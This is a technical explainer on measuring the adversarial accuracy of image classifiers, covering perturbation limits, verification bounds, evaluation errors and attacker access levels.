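# Adversarial accuracy: measuring whether a classifier's decisions hold when its inputs are perturbed

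## What adversarial accuracy measures

Adversarial accuracy measures how well a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An evaluator takes test inputs with known labels and runs one or more attacks, which search for a small change to each input that would make the model err. The score is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. Clean accuracy, the more familiar score, is the same share measured on unmodified test inputs. A model can have a clean accuracy close to 100% and an adversarial accuracy close to zero.

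Attacks on learned classifiers go back at least to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could defeat a linear spam filter by adding innocuous words to their emails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class. For every network and image they tried, it found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 51% with noise that made the images barely readable, but 0% with adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

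Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the problem as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

min over θ of the average, over inputs x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Measuring adversarial accuracy involves only the inner problem, because the weights are fixed and the evaluator wants to know how much harm an allowed change can do.

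### Logits, margins and distances

For each input x a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. If y is the correct class and z_k(x) is the logit of class k, then

margin(x) = z_y(x) − (the highest z_k(x) among the other classes).

The margin is positive when the classifier is correct and negative when it is wrong. Any allowed modification that makes the margin negative is an adversarial example, and the attacker needs to find one.

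Before the test starts, the evaluator must define which changes to an input are allowed. The perturbation set of an input contains all the modified versions that the attacker may use, usually those within some distance ε of the original that are still valid inputs (for example, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, so under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 the attacker can shift every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so every changed pixel adds to it. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

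Adversarial accuracy assumes that perturbing an input does not change its true label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, that evaluators typically choose the perturbation set so that this holds for every point in it. If ε is so large that the attacker can turn a 3 into a legible 8, a model that answers "8" is correct, but the score counts its answer as an error.

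### Three accuracies and their order

A model is robust at a test input x if it assigns the highest logit to the correct class y for every x′ in the perturbation set of x. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the model is robust.

This quantity is hard to compute because its definition covers every image in the perturbation set. Suppose each pixel of a 28-by-28 image may shift by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels. Each pixel then has up to 17 possible values, so the set holds up to 17⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 965 digits. An attack tests perhaps a few thousand of them. Adversarial accuracy is based on this finite search. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example.

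Papers use different names for these measures. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the exact quantity. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses it for accuracy under one fixed attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising that usage. Croce and colleagues define "robust accuracy" over all possible perturbations, but also use the term for the accuracy they measure under their attacks. Readers therefore have to check whether a published figure came from a search or a proof.

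Proofs give the third quantity. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists in a perturbation set, and verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it has succeeded. The order of the three accuracies follows from looking at one test input at a time. Give each input three marks, each either 0 or 1:

- v = 1 if the verifier has proved the input safe;
- r = 1 if the model is in fact correct at every point of the perturbation set;
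- a = 1 if the model is correct on the original and on every point the attack tried.

If the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then v = 1 forces r = 1, so v ≤ r. The points the attack tried all belong to the perturbation set, so a model that is correct on the whole set is correct on them too, and r ≤ a. Averaging over the test inputs gives

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

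Clean accuracy sits at the top of the chain, because the unmodified input is itself one of the points that must come out right.

The derivation also shows what can break the inequality. A bug in the verifier can make the left-hand figure too high, and an attack that uses inputs outside the perturbation set can make the right-hand figure too low by counting successes on those inputs. The three numbers are comparable only if they refer to the same model, test inputs and perturbation set.

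If an evaluator counts an input as an error when any of several attacks succeeds on it, adding an attack can only lower adversarial accuracy or leave it unchanged, and can never bring it below true robust accuracy. So of two valid attack results for one model, the lower is always the better estimate of robust accuracy.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If a claimed adversarial example is within ε of the original input and the model misclassifies it, this proves that the model is not robust at that input. Checking this takes one distance measurement and one run of the model. A failed attack does not settle whether the model is robust, because it tries only a vanishing fraction of the points within ε, and an adversarial example may lie among the rest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the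 losses it reached clustered tightly, but they wrote that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Their result is good evidence of what PGD will find but weaker evidence that no such points exist.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation, so we can compute all the quantities and compare them. In this example, the classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. The logit of A is 2x₁ − x₂ and the logit of B is 0. All five test points belong to A, so the margin is 2x₁ − x₂, with weights (2, −1). The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ limit.

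Moving the point by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂. The most harmful change lowers x₁ by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.2, and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.1. The total reduction of 0.3 is the largest possible because each coordinate moves as far as allowed in its harmful direction. In general, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers a linear margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3.

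Now add a weak attack that moves only the first coordinate. It lowers each margin by 0.2.

| Test point (x₁, x₂) | Original margin | Margin after the weak attack | Margin after the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.3, 0.35) | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Share correct | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

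Clean accuracy is 4/5 and true robust accuracy is 3/5. Adversarial accuracy measured with the weak attack is also 4/5, which wrongly suggests that the attack causes no loss of accuracy. The measurement is wrong because the point (0.3, 0.35) has an adversarial example at (0.2, 0.45) that the weak attack does not test.

A crude verifier errs in the other direction. Suppose it treats both coordinates as if they had the larger weight, 2, and so allows for the margin to fall by 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. This bound is sound, because the real fall never exceeds it, but it is loose. The verifier can prove only the points with margins 0.8 and 0.5 safe, so verified accuracy is 2/5. The point with margin 0.35 is robust, but the verifier can't prove it. The three accuracies are 2/5 ≤ 3/5 ≤ 4/5.

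True robust accuracy also depends on the choice of distance. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the attacker's best move is to shift the input directly against the weight vector, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. The fourth point then stays correctly classified with a margin of about 0.03, and true robust accuracy rises to 4/5 for the same model and the same ε.

The damage is modest with two inputs, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of inputs. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts a linear score by ε·m·n. In the example, that is 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image and the same average weight, the shift would be nearly 118, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. Random noise is a poor substitute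 for an attack because its changes mostly cancel in the sum, whereas an attacker chooses every change to move the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Their attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because logistic regression is linear, this attack produces exactly the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ box. The remaining 1% is therefore the model's true robust accuracy for that perturbation set, and no other attack within the set could lower it.

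### The same gap in a real network

For a network with hidden layers an attack loses that exactness, and the three accuracies come apart. Tjeng and colleagues measured how far, using a verifier that is complete as well as sound: given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. On one small convolutional network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it settled every test image at an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.4. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

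| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.87% |
| Adversarial accuracy under PGD | 60.78% |
| True robust accuracy | 51.02% |
| Verified accuracy with an earlier, incomplete verifier | 37.51% |

Together, PGD and the earlier verifier established only that adversarial accuracy was between 37.51% and 60.78%, which left about 23% of the test images undecided. The complete verifier showed that more than half of these images were robust. The others, nearly one in ten test images, had adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

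An ε of 0.4 is large, and PGD did better at smaller limits. On a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.1, the adversarial accuracy measured with PGD exceeded the true value by only 0.27 percentage points. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay at a distance close to ε. In the linear example, the fourth point's nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond a distance of 0.083, close to the limit of 0.1, so an attack has to get the direction almost right.

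Misses of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. At ε = 0.3, two of the MNIST networks were 3 percentage points apart under PGD, but only about 1.6 points apart under the verifier's much tighter bounds. The ranking was the same in both cases, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this, because one model's upper bound can exceed its true adversarial accuracy by more than the other's.

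### Why nobody computes the exact value in general

Although a complete verifier can settle every image for one network, researchers still report adversarial accuracy because robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly. Croce and colleagues state that for perturbation sets defined by an ℓp distance, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2, the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves them in time that grows only polynomially with problem size, and most researchers believe that none exists.

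The difficulty comes from the nonlinear parts of the network. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so at any given input it is either on or off. Within a region of inputs where every ReLU keeps the same state, the network is linear, and finding the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But m ReLUs have up to 2ᵐ patterns of on and off states, and the worst perturbation could be in the region for any of them.

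*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that, for purely linear networks, deciding robustness at an input under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance takes polynomial time, as the worked example would suggest. For ReLU networks, a claim that the model is *not* robust has a short certificate, consisting of the on/off pattern at which the model fails and the rival class that wins. One linear program can confirm this certificate. No comparably short certificate is known for the claim that the model *is* robust, which parallels the asymmetry between successful and failed attacks.

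Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They start from an NP-complete problem: given a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, decide whether its nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. They build a network with one input per node, whose output is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. When the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. They show that the output can exceed zero somewhere exactly when a suitable split exists, so a fast and exact verifier would also solve the graph problem quickly.

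A smaller ε does not make the problem easier. Halving all the inputs of this network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues conclude that the hardness comes from the ReLU layer itself, whatever the shape or size of the perturbation set, as long as the set contains some small ball.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is hard even for deep networks only four units wide that take a single number between 0 and 1. Approximation is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial ℓ1 distance to within a factor of roughly ln n, for a network of n neurons. The hardness results above assume only that P and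 NP differ, which has not been proved.

All of these are worst-case results, so they may depend on contrived weights that training would not produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests one version of this concern by adding a little random noise to every weight of a hard network. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network noised in this way. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so it leaves open how hard verification is in practice.

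How many cases a verifier can settle varies from model to model. Tjeng and colleagues ran theirs on two MNIST networks with identical architectures, 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. For the first network, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average and settled every case. For the second, which was trained by a different method, it took 136 seconds per image and left about 3% of the test images undecided at the time limit. The second network had an average of 546 ReLUs that the verifier could not prove to be always on or always off within the perturbation set, compared with 121 for the first. Croce and colleagues judge that exact methods do not scale to large enough models, and that proofs often greatly underestimate the robustness of models that were not trained to be verified. Their leaderboard therefore reports only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, which is the accuracy that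 remains after the attacks.

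## Choosing the perturbations, the test inputs and the denominator

An adversarial accuracy of 54% means little until the evaluator states which changes the attacker could make, which inputs the attacker could change, and what the 54% is a share of. Evaluators should make these choices before running any attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities the threat model, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. In most image tests, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class.

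### Distance, ε and units

The right distance depends on the data. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 suit images, whose pixel values vary almost continuously. If every feature is either 0 or 1, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the changed features instead. Image researchers have settled on a few standard limits, all for pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Limit | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
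| CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs, ten classes) | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Shift each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, about 3% of the range |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Shift all 3,072 values by 2.3 steps each, or a single value by 127 steps |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Shift every colour value by up to 4 steps, about 1.6% of the range |
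| MNIST (28-by-28 grey digits) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Shift each of the 784 values by up to 76 steps, 30% of the range |

Croce and colleagues took the first three limits from earlier literature for their leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses them. MNIST allows a much larger ε because its digits are nearly black and white. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

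The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 limit, while shifting a single value by 100/255 satisfies the ℓ2 limit but breaks the ℓ∞ one. If every value is shifted by the same amount, doubling an image's width and height doubles the ℓ2 distance but leaves the ℓ∞ distance unchanged.

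A new application has no standard ε, so the evaluator has to justify one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, does this by inspecting attacked images at several values of ε. It reports that changes were imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used volunteers instead. Each participant saw 50 images, some clean and some attacked with ε from 1/255 to 8/255, and had to identify the altered ones.

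The attacker must also stay within the valid input range, here 0 to 1, because an image file can't contain values outside it. Most pixels in MNIST are black and can only get brighter, so this rules out half of the nominal changes to them.

Image files also store brightness in whole steps, whereas attacks usually work with decimals. Rounding an attacked image can therefore make a successful attack fail or push the perturbation over the limit. Some papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is slightly less than eight steps, so a change of exactly eight steps exceeds that limit.

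Normalisation causes a larger error. Many image models first subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is around 0.25 for ordinary photographs. If the evaluator applies ε = 8/255 to the normalised values, the attacker can change the actual pixels by only about 2/255. The perturbation limit is then about a quarter of the reported one, and the score is too high. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on pixels between 0 and 1. Otherwise the evaluator has to divide ε by the standard deviation of each colour channel and convert the valid pixel range to normalised values.

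### Checking that the attack kept to the limit

Even experienced researchers can apply ε incorrectly. In 2024 a group including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr attacked a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the image. They reported that its adversarial accuracy fell to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025), who co-developed the defence, traced the result to a bug in the attack. Fort found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and that each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 8n/255 after n rounds, or 160/255 after 20. When Fort ran the code, the change after each of the first four rounds was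 about 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255.

The attackers confirmed the error and published a corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). With perturbations kept within 8/255, they still cut the defence's adversarial accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defence was much weaker than its developers had claimed, but the earlier figure of nearly zero was wrong.

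Zhang and colleagues now recommend using two scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the attacked images. The second, which shares no code with the attack, loads those images with the original data and evaluates the defence on the attacked images. It can also measure the largest change to any pixel. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that the largest change in its saved images was exactly 8/255 in every test condition. A maximum above ε would invalidate the successes, while one far below ε would suggest that the attack had not used the full perturbation allowed.

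### Which inputs go in the denominator

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and still classifies 540 of those correctly after the attack. The model's adversarial accuracy, as a percentage, then depends on which published definition is used.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy over all inputs | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| Survival among inputs that were correct at first | 540 / 900 | 60% |
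| Attack success rate | 360 / 900 | 40% |

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, use the first and third formulas, so their accuracies and success rates don't add up to 100%. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software library, gives the name "adversarial accuracy" to the second. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, which documents another library, uses "robust" for performance over all samples and "adversarial" for performance over those that were correct at first. A reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert between them:

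adversarial accuracy over all inputs = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

In the example, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model classifies 800 of the same 1,000 images correctly and still classifies 520 of them correctly under attack. It scores 52% over all inputs, below the first model's 54%, but 65% over the initially correct ones, above the first model's 60%. Someone who wants to know how often the system will be right under attack should use accuracy over all inputs. Accuracy over the initially correct inputs measures only how many correct classifications survive the attack, so a model that classifies just ten images correctly would score 100% if it still classified those ten correctly under attack.

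Mixing denominators also distorts differences. HEART suggests subtracting either score from clean accuracy to show the effect of an attack. For the first model, 90% − 54% gives 36 points, which is the actual loss of accuracy. Subtracting 60% instead gives 30 points, which has no direct meaning because the two percentages are calculated over different sets of images.

Targeted attacks need separate treatment. Dong and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose, and they divide by all inputs. An attack can therefore reduce the model's accuracy to a very low level and still have a low targeted success rate, if the wrong answers are seldom the chosen class.

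Evaluators usually skip images the model already misclassifies, since these count as errors whatever the attack does. But a model that makes random choices each time it runs can misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked every image when testing the randomised defence, including those it had misclassified at first.

### Correct decisions and stable decisions

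A decision can be stable without being correct. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an altered input as an adversarial example whenever the model classifies it differently from the original, even if the original prediction was wrong. These papers measure decision stability, the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same under attack.

To measure it, the evaluator has to target the model's original prediction instead of the true label. The two are the same for the 900 correctly classified images, so the 540 that withstood the first attack still count. The 100 misclassified images need a new attack that tries to change the model's wrong prediction. If the prediction stays the same for 30 of them, 540 + 30 = 570 of the 1,000 decisions are stable, or 57%.

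Stability is useful when the inputs have no labels, such as data from a system already in use, but it doesn't measure quality. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image has a stability of 100% and an accuracy of 10%, because the ten classes are equally common. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) requires predictions to be both correct and stable. For a model without randomness, this gives the true robust accuracy defined earlier.

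### How many test inputs, and how to compare two models

Attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on part of the test set. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, and Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for some of their comparisons. A random sample gives an estimate whose 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

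where p is the measured share and n the number of images. At p = 0.54 this gives ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images, ±1.0 with 10,000 and ±9.8 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many images. The evaluator should draw the sample at random before seeing any attack results, and keep it for every model.

A "±" in a paper may measure a different source of variation. Zhang and colleagues report a best result of 10.9% ± 2.4 on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where 2.4 is the standard deviation over ten runs of the randomised defence on the same images. It excludes the sampling error from the choice of images, which is about ±6 points by the formula. Their conclusion still holds because the defence's earlier score was about 62%, but 100 images would be too few to distinguish a defence at 11% from one at 14%.

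The margin of error also doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed. These misses can only make the score too high, and testing more images won't correct this. An evaluator who runs a weak attack on 10,000 images will get a small margin of error around an inflated score.

When two models face the same images, comparing them image by image is more sensitive than comparing their totals. Suppose that under attack, model A classifies 540 of 1,000 images correctly and model B classifies 560 correctly. If the models had faced separate random samples, the difference of 2 points would have a margin of ±4.4, and B's lead could easily be chance. But suppose both models are correct on 515 of the same images, only A is correct on 25, and only B is correct on 45. Only the 70 images on which one model is correct and the other is wrong affect the difference, so the margin shrinks to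 about 1.96 × √70 / 1,000, or ±1.6 points, which is smaller than B's lead. This calculation assumes that the attack works equally well on both models, which the evaluator has to check separately.

### Accuracy as a function of ε

Testing at a single ε gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. For the linear classifier from the previous section, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower a point's margin by up to 3ε. The four correctly classified points have margins of 0.8, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, so they fail once ε passes 0.267, 0.167, 0.117 and 0.083 respectively. True robust accuracy therefore starts at 4/5 and drops by 1/5 at each of these values until it reaches zero.

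Carlini and colleagues recommend such a curve for every evaluation. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve in one run, since the evaluator only has to sort the resulting distances. An attack that works at a fixed ε needs a new run for each value, or a binary search over ε for each image.

Curves matter for comparisons because they can cross. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks and found that the ranking of defences changed with ε. This happened with two of their CIFAR-10 models under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The first, "Convex", is a network trained so that its robustness can be proved, and the second, "RSE", averages predictions over random noise.

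| | Convex | RSE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.3% | 86.1% |
| Median smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy at ε = 8/255 (0.031) | 34.3% | 23.5% |

RSE leads without an attack and at the median, but Convex leads by more than 10 points at the standard limit. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make either model look better.

The shape of the curve can also show that an attack has failed. A larger perturbation set contains every point of the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a model with an adversarial accuracy of 0% at ε = 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The attacker could have reused the earlier adversarial examples at the larger limit, so the rise means the attack failed. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same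 plain grey. The model assigns that grey image a single class, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%.

Some papers reduce the curve to one number. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers, uses a Robustness Index, the average accuracy between ε = 0 and a chosen maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

For the linear classifier, the index is 0.77 with ε_max = 0.1 and 0.42 with ε_max = 0.3, so two indices are comparable only if they use the same ε_max. Holistic AI offers another summary, "empirical robustness", which averages the relative size of the successful perturbations. Higher values are supposed to be better, but according to the documentation, a model whose answers never change gets 0, the lowest score.

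### Do ℓp limits test the right thing?

Critics object that ℓp distances such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 don't match what people see or what attackers do. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left makes no noticeable difference to a viewer, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. A small ℓ∞ change can also alter what an image shows. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the relationship between these distances and human perception as "not straightforward".

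*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) argues that no choice of ε can repair this. For example, two changes to a photograph of a rose hip can have the same ℓ∞ size even though only one leaves the fruit recognisable. If ε is large enough to include the harmless change, it also includes the harmful one, and the test demands the answer "rose hip" for an image that no longer shows one. Shrinking ε to exclude the harmful change also excludes the harmless one. Perfect robust accuracy might therefore be neither achievable nor desirable. A neural network trained to imitate human judgement could measure distance instead, but such networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

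Perturbations at the standard limit are more visible on some images than on others. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measured attacks at 8/255 with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which 0 means identical. The attacked images scored 0.067 on average, compared with 0.006 for re-saving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The attacks therefore changed the images about as much as the small crop did, though on some images a careful viewer could see the change.

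Real attackers also work under other constraints. A malware author can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign makes a large change to a small area and cannot set individual pixels in the camera's image.

Defenders of ℓp limits concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Croce and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *Position*, and add that using a fixed ball around each image made it possible to compare methods quantitatively. They contrast this with attacks on language models, where researchers rarely agree on a limit and progress is harder to track. *Adversarial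 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that an attacker without limits can usually bypass any defence, so tests without limits can't be used to compare defences.

The argument for repeatability is strong, because any two laboratories can check whether a change is within 8/255 and will agree on the answer. The argument for necessity is weaker, because it depends on a realistic attacker being able to make the small, exact changes that the test allows. Someone who uploads an image file can do this, but someone who puts a sticker on an object may not be able to. A low score proves that the model's decisions are fragile, but the evaluator must still show that an attacker in the intended setting could exploit this.

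Some evidence links the scores to human-like perception. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary in only about 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy at 8/255 had sets with fewer dimensions, so the score tracks a real difference between models. But even the most robust networks remained far from the human figure of about 20.

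### Attacked images that people also misread

The standard CIFAR-10 limit on perturbation size is supposed to leave the true class of every image unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on a model that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. They asked three people and the AI model GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. The people also rated their confidence as low or high, and afterwards classified the clean versions.

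The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the attack made the images harder for them too. On average, they identified roughly 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also identified the 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the model, and the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%.

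These figures imply that any model that sees as people do would score below 100%, but how far below depends on how one counts the doubtful images. A model that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%. The maximum rises to about 97% if only the roughly 280 images that seem to show a different class count against the model, since the original label is no worse than any other for an image with no clear object. The researchers separately forecast, from how scores grow with model size and training data, that scores will level off near 90%.

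The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. They examined only images that the model had failed on, so removing invalid ones could only raise the model's score. The 727 images also come from attacks on one model, and attacks on another model would produce different images. The corrected score therefore can't replace the ordinary one in comparisons between models.

Other observations give weaker support to the same conclusion. Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same classes as the model. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own successful attacks on the same defence and found that some changes resembled the new class, such as a cat that had become doglike, but others had no visible meaning.

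Invalid images explain only part of the gap between models' scores and 100%. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has an adversarial accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 15 points below the lowest of these ceilings.

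## What access to the model each attack needs

Even with the perturbation set and test inputs fixed, the score depends on how much access the attack has to the model. An evaluator who has the weights can compute how to change every pixel to do the most harm. Someone who can only upload images to a web service has to find harmful changes by trial and error, usually misses some, and so reports a higher score. The table lists four levels of access, from most to least. A query is one run of the target model on one input.

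| Access | What the evaluator must be able to call | Example attacks | Rough cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and its gradients | PGD, DeepFool | Tens to thousands of gradient computations |
| Scores | The model, which returns a score for every class | Square Attack | Tens to hundreds of queries on undefended models; budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Label only | The model, which returns only the predicted class | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | From under 100 queries to over a million |
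| No queries | Nothing until the final test | Transfer from a substitute model | None during the search, one to check the result |

Papers on attacks use "black-box" for everything below white-box access, including access to scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts access to output probabilities as "grey-box". A report should therefore say exactly what the model returned to the attacker.

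### Weights and gradients

White-box attacks such as PGD use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. An evaluator who can't run a backward pass could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and recording the scores. But the attack needs a new gradient at every step, and each estimate takes 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

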